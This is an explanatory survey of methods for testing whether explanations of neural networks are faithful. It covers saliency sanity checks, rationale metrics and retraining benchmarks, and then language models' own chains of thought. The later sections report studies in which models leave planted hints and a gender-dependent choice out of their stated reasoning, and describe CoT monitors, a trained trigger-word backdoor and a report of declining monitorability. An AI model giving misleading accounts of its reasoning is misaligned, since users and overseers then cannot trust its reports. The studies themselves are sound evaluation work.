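A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the pixels that an attribution method scores highly. The researchers replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, until nothing the network had learned was left. After each step, they made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

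In a second test, researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". The network memorised the labels well enough to get more than 95% of the training examples right, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't be showing what the properly trained network learned about shoes and shirts.

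Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of an image from the activations of a late layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps showed no change however many layers had random weights. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so someone judging these maps by eye would probably have accepted them.

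With Integrated Gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar to the original. But when the comparison included the scores' signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the bird's visibility to the formula, which multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the network computes. Someone looking only at which pixels were bright would not notice that the trained weights had been replaced.

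Passing a sanity check shows only that a map depends on the weights or the labels. A method that scrambled the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the task. Its experiments used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. These modified checks gave no reason to prefer either method. When an image contains a single object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond most to that object's edges, so similar maps do not prove that the method does not depend on the network's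 weights.

### Keeping or deleting the highlighted words

In *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks for testing rationales, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures that apply to a single explanation. A rationale is a part of the text that a person or model selects as the reason for an output. Human annotators marked rationales in every dataset, so a model's rationales can be compared with theirs. But a match shows only that the rationale is plausible. Rawal and colleagues object to comparisons with a fixed ideal explanation because such comparisons reward the same explanation for every model that gives the same answer, even if the models rely on different features.

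Sufficiency and comprehensiveness compare the rationale with the model's behaviour instead:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

Here x is the text, R is the rationale, and s is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. A good rationale has a low sufficiency value, meaning that this probability is almost as high with the rationale alone as with the whole text, and a high comprehensiveness value, meaning that the probability is much lower when the rationale is removed.

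Suppose a network gives the review "great, not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and two explanations of this output each highlight one word.

| Highlighted word | Probability with only this word | Probability without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

For the input "great, not bad", "great" is the better explanation by sufficiency because it is enough by itself for a positive rating. By comprehensiveness, "not" is the better explanation because deleting it and leaving "great, bad" lowers the rating more than deleting "great" and leaving "not bad". Whether the model "relied on" the word "great" depends on whether relying on a word means that the word was enough or that it was needed.

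Together, the two measures also distinguish the networks with two inputs, x1 and x2. When both inputs are present and either is enough, an explanation that names only x1 scores 0 on both measures, which is the best sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness. If the network needs both inputs, the same explanation scores 1 on both, which is the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness. In either case, the explanation could look perfect or useless if only one measure were used.

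### Testing the size of the scores

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness only use the list of selected words, so they ignore how large each word's score was. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure that tests the numbers themselves, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019):

infidelity = the average over I of ( φ · I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

I is a perturbation, meaning an amount to subtract from each feature, and φ is the list of scores. φ · I multiplies each score by the amount subtracted from that feature and adds the results, giving the drop in output that the scores predict. The part in square brackets is the actual drop. An infidelity of 0 means the scores predicted every drop exactly.

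In the invented review, deleting "great" lowers the probability by 0.3 and deleting "not" lowers it by 0.5. If these deletions are the only perturbations and are equally likely, scores of 0.3 for "great" and 0.5 for "not" have an infidelity of 0. Swapping the two scores makes each prediction wrong by 0.2 and raises the infidelity to 0.04.

Other perturbations would favour other scores. In the earlier network, where either x1 or x2 is enough and both are present, deleting one input at a time never changes the output, so the best scores are 0 and 0. Deleting both at once lowers the output by 1, so for that perturbation any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect. If all three deletions are equally likely, the best scores are one third each, and the infidelity is still 1/9 because no pair of scores can predict all three results. An infidelity above zero may therefore come from giving each feature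 only one score, in which case a better method of calculating the scores would not remove it.

Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different set of perturbations. This clarifies how the methods are related, but it also lets whoever chooses the perturbations decide which method scores best. Rawal and colleagues make the same complaint about a related measure, which alters the highest-scoring features and records how far the output moves. They write that LIME or SHAP gets a perfect score with a suitable choice of alterations.

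### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The central flaw of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity is that they all depend on how the network responds to altered inputs. A review reduced to "Great, bad" and a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out are both unlike normal training data, and training does not ensure sensible outputs on such inputs. If the output changes after a deletion, the network may have lost information it was using, or it may only be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input.

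In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much a network's accuracy can fall because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information needed, so the original network's accuracy fell more because the images were unfamiliar than because information was missing.

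Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the network after each deletion, a procedure they called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They made a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each level of deletion, from 10% to 90% of the pixels. If the highest-scoring pixels are the informative ones, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels.

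Retraining the model after deleting features was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were deleted in that order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

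Hooker and colleagues found that, on three collections of photographs, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking at finding the informative pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, clearly beat the random ranking. But in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a large benchmark from 2024, Klein, Lüth and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from adding such noise-based steps.

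ROAR also provides little information about any one output, because it evaluates a new network instead of the one that produced the output. For example, if researchers erased the laterality marker from every X-ray and retrained a network that had relied on it, the new network might learn to use the patient's position and be just as accurate. By ROAR's standard, the original maps would then have highlighted something unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone. They measure accuracy at several levels of deletion partly so that they can detect such redundancy from a sudden drop.

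*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels, a clue the original network never had. If a map traces a bird closely, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in the results of ROAR and of ROAD, a related test that fills the gaps by interpolation.

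### Replacing pixels with adversarial values

A newer proposal leaves the network alone and changes what goes into the gaps. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, a preprint from May, fill them with values from an adversarial copy of the input. To make this copy, a program nudges every number in the input a little in the direction that increases the network's error, and repeats this ten times while keeping the total change within a limit. Hsieh and colleagues set the limit so that the complete adversarial copy brings the network's accuracy down to about the level of guessing. The name stands for Adversarial Information Masking, and the altered input is

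x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × x_adv

where M is 1 for the features to replace and 0 for the others. Since the replacement values stay close to the originals, there are no grey patches or stretches of silence.

The test runs in two directions. One run replaces the highest-scoring features first and the other replaces the lowest-scoring first. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should fall faster in the first run. The gap between the two runs gives the method's score:

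gap = the average over k of ( A_low(k) − A_high(k) ) / ( A(none) − A(all) )

A is the network's accuracy, and k is the share of features replaced so far. The denominator is the accuracy lost when every feature is replaced.

Random scores provide a check on the test itself because they contain no information about the network, so their gap should be about zero. With adversarial values, the gap averaged at most 0.003 in each of the six settings, which covered images, audio and brain recordings (EEG). It reached 0.088 with interpolation for audio spectrograms and 0.126 with zeros for time segments of EEG, but on images zeros did about as well as adversarial values on this check.

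The verdicts depended heavily on the choice of filling. The table gives average gaps for audio spectrograms, where plain gradients looked excellent under interpolation but almost worthless with adversarial values.

| Scores | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.003 | 0.657 | 0.267 |
| Gradients without their signs | 0.427 | 0.367 | 0.228 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |

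Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the explanation methods by their results in each run and compared the two rankings. Adversarial values gave the best agreement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, network and type of feature. Their advantage was clear for audio and EEG but slight for images, where adversarial values came first in five of nine cases and interpolation in the other four. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, interpolation gave better agreement for all three networks. With zeros, the two rankings were negatively correlated in six of the nine image cases, so methods that ranked high in one run tended to rank low in the other.

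These results are strong evidence that the filling affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that adversarial values give the right one. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistent rankings can still be biased. The adversarial copy comes from the network's own gradients, so to a first approximation, replacing a feature with its adversarial value raises the error in proportion to the absolute size of that feature's gradient. This favors methods that score features by gradient size, and it may partly explain why dropping the signs helped so much on spectrograms. A network can also be easy to fool through features it hardly uses on ordinary inputs. The experiments did not include language models, and because the gap is based on accuracy over many inputs, it cannot show whether a particular map is faithful.

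Rawal and colleagues propose a test, AXE, that doesn't alter inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for a patient, finds the real patients in the data who are most similar on those features, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original patient. An explanation does well if the prediction is correct. This resembles simulatability, except that a simple program makes the prediction instead of a person. In their experiments, AXE detected every case in which a developer had disguised a discriminatory model by changing its behaviour on unrealistic inputs, a trick that can fool LIME and SHAP.

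But a feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. For example, postcode can predict the output of a model that uses only income if postcode and income are correlated. An explanation that names postcode could then score well on AXE, even though changing the postcode would not change the output. Testing whether a feature affects the output requires changing the input, but researchers can choose a change that looks realistic, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between real X-rays.

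### Networks with known mechanisms

Another approach is to build a network whose workings are known in advance and check whether an explanation recovers them. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour. They call the result a set of unit tests, after the short checks programmers write for individual pieces of code. One network adds up its inputs with fixed weights, and another computes a logical AND. In a third, one feature can cancel another, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring just after a patient has taken a drug that lowers fever.

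Lee and colleagues calculated the expected scores for most of these networks by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. The table gives the average squared error of each of four methods against those scores.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values from sampled orders | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
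| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

All four methods handle the weighted sum, but none is best on both of the harder networks. Integrated Gradients is perfect on AND, but when one feature cancels another, the gradients inside the hand-built network drop to zero, so both features get a score of zero. KernelSHAP and the version that samples feature orders both estimate Shapley values, but KernelSHAP does so by fitting a weighted sum. Its much larger errors therefore probably come from how it estimates the values rather than from Shapley values themselves. A lender who reports "SHAP scores" without saying how the software estimated them omits a detail that can greatly affect their accuracy.

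Testing on networks with known mechanisms can also reveal software errors. In one such network, some inputs could not affect the output. DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a baseline, should have given these inputs almost no credit, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalising step in the wrong place. When they applied it as the original DeepLIFT paper recommends, the error fell to zero. With a trained network whose workings are unknown, a user could easily mistake such faulty scores for a discovery about the model.

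Lee and colleagues also trained a small Llama language model to answer with one fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word, with 1 as the ideal. For the version that responded most reliably to the trigger, deleting one token at a time scored 1.000, sampled Shapley values 0.669, LIME 0.367 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. Integrated Gradients may have scored low because it follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the points between two tokens don't correspond to meaningful words. For the version that responded less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

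The "correct" scores depend on a definition. Lee and colleagues mostly derived them by setting inputs to a baseline, so a method that accurately measures something else may be marked wrong. Scores for trained image networks are also hard to interpret. On images with balanced backgrounds, more than 90% of the attribution for one type of network fell on the foreground object, against about 70% for another type. Either the scores were less faithful for the second network, or it used the background more. Hand-built networks avoid this ambiguity, but Lee and colleagues concede that success on them does not guarantee success on networks in actual use. Still, if a method fails on a ten-input AND, users have good reason to distrust it where the output depends on several conditions at once.

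### Three measures and three winners

Measures of faithfulness often don't agree closely on how an explanation method ranks against others. Klein and colleagues tested 17 explanation methods with 20 measures on images and three-dimensional data. For each method, they checked whether the faithfulness measures agreed on its rank significantly more closely than random ranks would. On images, the measures did so in 44% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for a method that covers patches of the image one at a time to 100% for Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines.

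*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such conflicts can occur even for a simple, well-behaved model. In the paper's example, the model gives a score of 20 when all four features are present, and adding a feature never lowers the score. The paper compares three lists of attribution scores, using the two highest-scoring features in each as the rationale.

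| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each list does best on one measure because the measures test different facts about the same model. The first list gives the exact drop in score from removing each feature alone, so it does best on infidelity, which uses only those removals in this example. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points, more than any other single removal. But the model scores only 1 when given just features 1 and 2, whereas it scores 7 when given just features 2 and 3. Deleting features 3 and 4 lowers the score to 1, so that pair does best on comprehensiveness.

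Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting each measure into three choices. The first is the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to try. Next comes the assessment, which says what counts as a good response from the model, and finally the aggregation, which combines the assessments into one number. In symbols,

faithfulness(e) = 𝒜 over ω of ℓ(ω)

where e is the explanation, ω a comparison, ℓ the assessment and 𝒜 the aggregation. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. For example, comprehensiveness makes a single comparison, with the rationale deleted, and rewards a large drop. Sufficiency also makes only one, with everything else deleted, and rewards a small drop. Infidelity tries many perturbations, penalises the squared error of each prediction, and takes the average. Another measure, faithfulness correlation,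 replaces random sets of features with baseline values and calculates how closely the drops in output track the total scores of those sets.

On this account, the measures test different claims, so averaging their results would not give a better estimate of any single quantity. Highlighting a word does not specify whether the word was needed for the output or was enough to produce it, and a score does not specify which change it predicts. An explanation can be tested only after someone states the claim.

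### Whether the purpose can settle the choice

Shanklin and colleagues propose that the purpose of an explanation can justify choosing one claim, and therefore one measure, over another. The invented review partly supports this. Suppose the network classifies a review as positive if the probability is above 0.5. Someone who wants to change the rating by deleting one word needs comprehensiveness, because deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.4 and changes the rating, while deleting "great" leaves it at 0.6. Someone who wants to know whether "great" is enough by itself for a positive rating needs sufficiency.

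A person testing an explanation could delete "not" from a review or replace it with a neutral word, and the network may respond differently to each change. They could also test one replacement, average the results of many, or record the worst result. The worst result is suitable for testing a claim that "great" guarantees a positive rating whatever the other words are, because an average could hide exceptions. However, the worst result over all possible reviews can rarely be calculated.

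An applicant's purpose can also favour a measure that fails to choose between short explanations. Suppose an applicant has both a low income and a recent default, and the lender refuses anyone with either. She wants to know what to fix, so comprehensiveness is the more suitable measure. Naming only her income or only the default scores zero, because the other problem is enough for a refusal. Naming both gets the full score. If the lender has room for just one reason, neither is enough for her purpose, which also gives no ground for preferring one over the other.

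Shanklin and colleagues also reach a partial result in their case study of the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants. The purpose of these notices supports a baseline close to the standard for approval but does not settle how to credit factors that act together. Purpose therefore rules out some measures but leaves more than one. People may also use the same explanation for different purposes. A lender that chose the purpose after seeing the results could justify almost any method, so the choice is more credible if the lender records it before running the tests. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the chosen measure with its justification, which would at least let others challenge it.

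Their claim that all these measures share one standard of accuracy also depends partly on which measures they selected. All eight measure an explanation's accuracy by a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation follows it, and they limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied. Two networks that give the same output for every input would get identical results on all eight, even if they computed it in completely different ways. This doesn't matter to an applicant who wants to know what to change, but a developer can't use any of these measures to find a faulty step inside the network.

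## Reasons a language model gives for its own answers

LIME, SHAP and the other methods that explain an output through its input examine the network from outside. People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, is written in full sentences and can include conditions and exceptions that a list of scores leaves out. It may even be worded as a description of the model's own steps, but like any explanation, it can be plausible without being faithful.

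### How a model comes to state reasons

A language model generates its reasons the same way it generates all its text, one likely token at a time. Its early training rewards it for predicting human text, which includes many explanations of human decisions. Later training rewards replies that people or automatic graders rate highly. Ordinary training never compares the stated reasons with the network's calculation, so a model that has refused a loan may give the reason a loan officer would usually give, whether or not that reason affected the output. Jacovi and Goldberg warned for the same reason about explanations written by a text generator separate from the model being explained. When a language model explains its own answer, one network produces both the answer and the explanation, so it might use information about how it reached the answer, but nothing forces it to.

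An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. The model reads the question and its own answer, then continues with text that fits both. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. For example, if a model works out 17 × 24 by first writing 340 and 68, it can add those numbers to get 408. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, often thousands of tokens, though many products show users only a summary.

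The steps a language model writes out can affect its answer without describing everything else that affected it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations of why writing out steps improves answers. The reasoning may happen in the written text, it may happen in the network's activations while the text reports only part of it, or the extra tokens may simply give the network more rounds of calculation. On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces the steps, which supports the third explanation. But researchers can also sometimes tell from the activations whether an answer will be right before the text reaches it, which fits the second.

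Wang favours the default assumption that a model's reasoning happens in its activations rather than in the text it writes, but concedes that many experiments change the text and the amount of computation at the same time. The written text matters most when a system forces the answer to depend on it, as when a model writes a short program that other software runs to get the answer.

Many researchers nevertheless treat the chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought in their models or datasets also presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

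### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that affected its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the positions of the answers. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

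In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

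Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. Three others gave the option in a tag labelled as the answer key, in a note about what the grading software expected, or as information from unauthorised access. The sixth only reordered the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint counted as an influence, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it.

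faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

For the five hints given in words, the rate was 7,161 out of 10,276, or 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size. The table also shows results from a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

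| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer-key tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading software | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search counts a chain of thought as acknowledging the hint if it mentions the opinion, even if it then gives separate reasons for choosing the same option. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on the opinion, which is harder to tell from the text. The rate therefore depends partly on what counts as acknowledging a hint.

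The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 2025 figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader criterion explain the difference. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from a project at Redwood Research, could not reproduce the 2025 figure either. Using the older Claude 3 Opus as the judge gave a result close to the published number, but Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as much more faithful. Nobody can tell which judge is right without labels known to be correct.

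That post also tested whether newer models still follow hints, because Anthropic had written in its documentation that recent models rarely do. All ten Claude models tested followed some hints, though the newer ones did so less than the older models in the 2025 study. All 30 models in the test, from several developers, acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. It is hard to judge whether a model relied on a correct hint, because the model may also have found a sound argument for the answer. Dropping questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint narrowed the median gap in acknowledgment rates from 34 to 19 percentage points. A human designed these experiments and an automated research system ran them, but for many of the newest models the system could read only summaries of the reasoning.

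Most users see only the final answer, which usually reveals less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study by Young, examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen a wrong option suggested by a hint. Young searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
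| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but the word counts don't establish that. A short answer leaves out most of a long reasoning text, and words on the list such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons. Whatever the cause, a person who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the influence.

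### What a missing hint leaves open

A chain of thought that omits a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be accurate. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling every such omission unfaithful, because this assumes that the network's calculation could be written out in full as a sequence of steps. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how omissions arise. A long chain of thought involves many small choices, such as which option to examine first or whether to recheck a result. A hint can influence these choices while each written step still looks sound. The text would then describe real steps without explaining why the reasoning went one way rather than another.

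METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made and tested a similar argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), which compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" at once, so it has little need to write it down. If a clue takes several steps to work out, the model needs the scratchpad, so traces of the work should appear there.

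METR tested models on hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. A correct answer given with a clue therefore almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, one of which required counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not solve without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of solving the clue nor mentioned it.

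METR's result depends on counting a chain of thought as faithful if it either mentions the clue or writes out the steps. METR gives the example of a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A chain of thought might claim that the multiplication came to the model in a dream, then correctly write out 16 and 23. It would pass because it shows the steps, even though it lies about where they came from. When METR required a mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. A reader could therefore be right to trust a chain of thought about the arithmetic but still be misled about why the model did it.

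METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the prompt and decide whether a clue had been used. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. Such a detector is useful to a developer who monitors many outputs, but less conclusive about any one of them. If 100 out of 10,000 outputs relied on a clue, it would flag about 99 of those 100 and 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

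The runs used an unusual prompt that made the models rely on the clues. Newer models may also behave differently. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting how the model behaves.

### Which written steps changed the answer

Hint tests examine one planted influence. Another approach measures which steps in an unaltered chain of thought made the answer more likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model first writes that the problem setup may contain a mistake and that it will check, and later writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. The first remark did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%, although the two remarks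 look equally important.

Like Macar and colleagues, Du and colleagues resampled the text. They let the model continue 50 times from just before a step and counted how often it reached its original final answer, then did the same from just after the step:

advantage = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before the step)

For the remark about point A, this is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. With 50 runs, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the researchers looked for lasting jumps across neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this standard in maths answers by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with its reasoning mode off.

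Readers can't easily pick out those steps from the text. Du and colleagues asked language models to judge each step's importance and scored how well the ratings identified the consequential ones. On problems like those used to train the specialised judges, the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the resampling. Specialised training raised the score to roughly half of that maximum for wrong answers, but only to 10–20% for right ones. Wrong answers may be easier partly because the error often appears in the last step, where the model states its result.

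The researchers also combined resampling with a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes in which, by strong consensus among readers, the author had behaved badly, and tested it with and without a cue suggesting otherwise. The model sided with the author in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15% when the cue was added. With the cue, the answer was usually close to certain from the start, and no later step changed its probability much, including any step that mentioned the cue. A chain of thought can therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the cue, even if that mention did not change the answer's probability.

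Low advantage doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary. Suppose a model always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Each resampled run works out the same parts again, so the probability of a correct answer stays at 100% throughout, even though the model may need to write out those parts every time. The test misses a cause when another would have produced the same result, as with the two rocks and the bottle.

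Unlike most tests of faithfulness, resampling gives a result about one particular output. But it takes a lot of computation, since a response with 300 steps would need about 15,000 continuations. The experiments also covered only small models, mostly on mathematics. The result shows the effect of adding a piece of text, but not what the network did with that text.

### Predicting answers to related questions

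An explanation written after the answer needs a different test, because the answer is already fixed. If the explanation describes the model's criteria correctly, a reader should be better at predicting the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea, known as simulatability, into a measure. For example, if a model gives different diagnoses for two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age.

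In one test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model sees the question, the answer and a similar question, and predicts how the first model will answer the similar one. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. Researchers then compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer to the similar question.

Researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing, and the seventh contained traffic dilemmas. In the first six, the second question in each pair described another real record that differed in at most two features, which avoided medically implausible patients. The researchers averaged the results from five predictors.

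The measure is the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the net share of a predictor's errors that explanations remove. For example, raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79 is a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations meant for users.

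The table gives results for ten of the models. An explanation counts as "highly misleading" if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
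| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. A model's faithfulness score also depends on which predictor is given its explanations. Explanations raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 77.9% to 83.2%, cutting its errors by about 24%, and Qwen3-32B's from 65.0% to 76.9%, cutting its errors by 34%.

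The gain varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%). In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when equal numbers would die, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

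Someone who read only the first explanation would have concluded that the model was applying a neutral rule about inaction. Only the genders had changed, so the rule alone cannot explain the two answers. Chance may have played a part, since this is one pair of runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times to estimate how much chance matters. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

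In income prediction, misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. The hidden social bias that the dilemma suggests was therefore not the usual pattern. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features relevant to the task.

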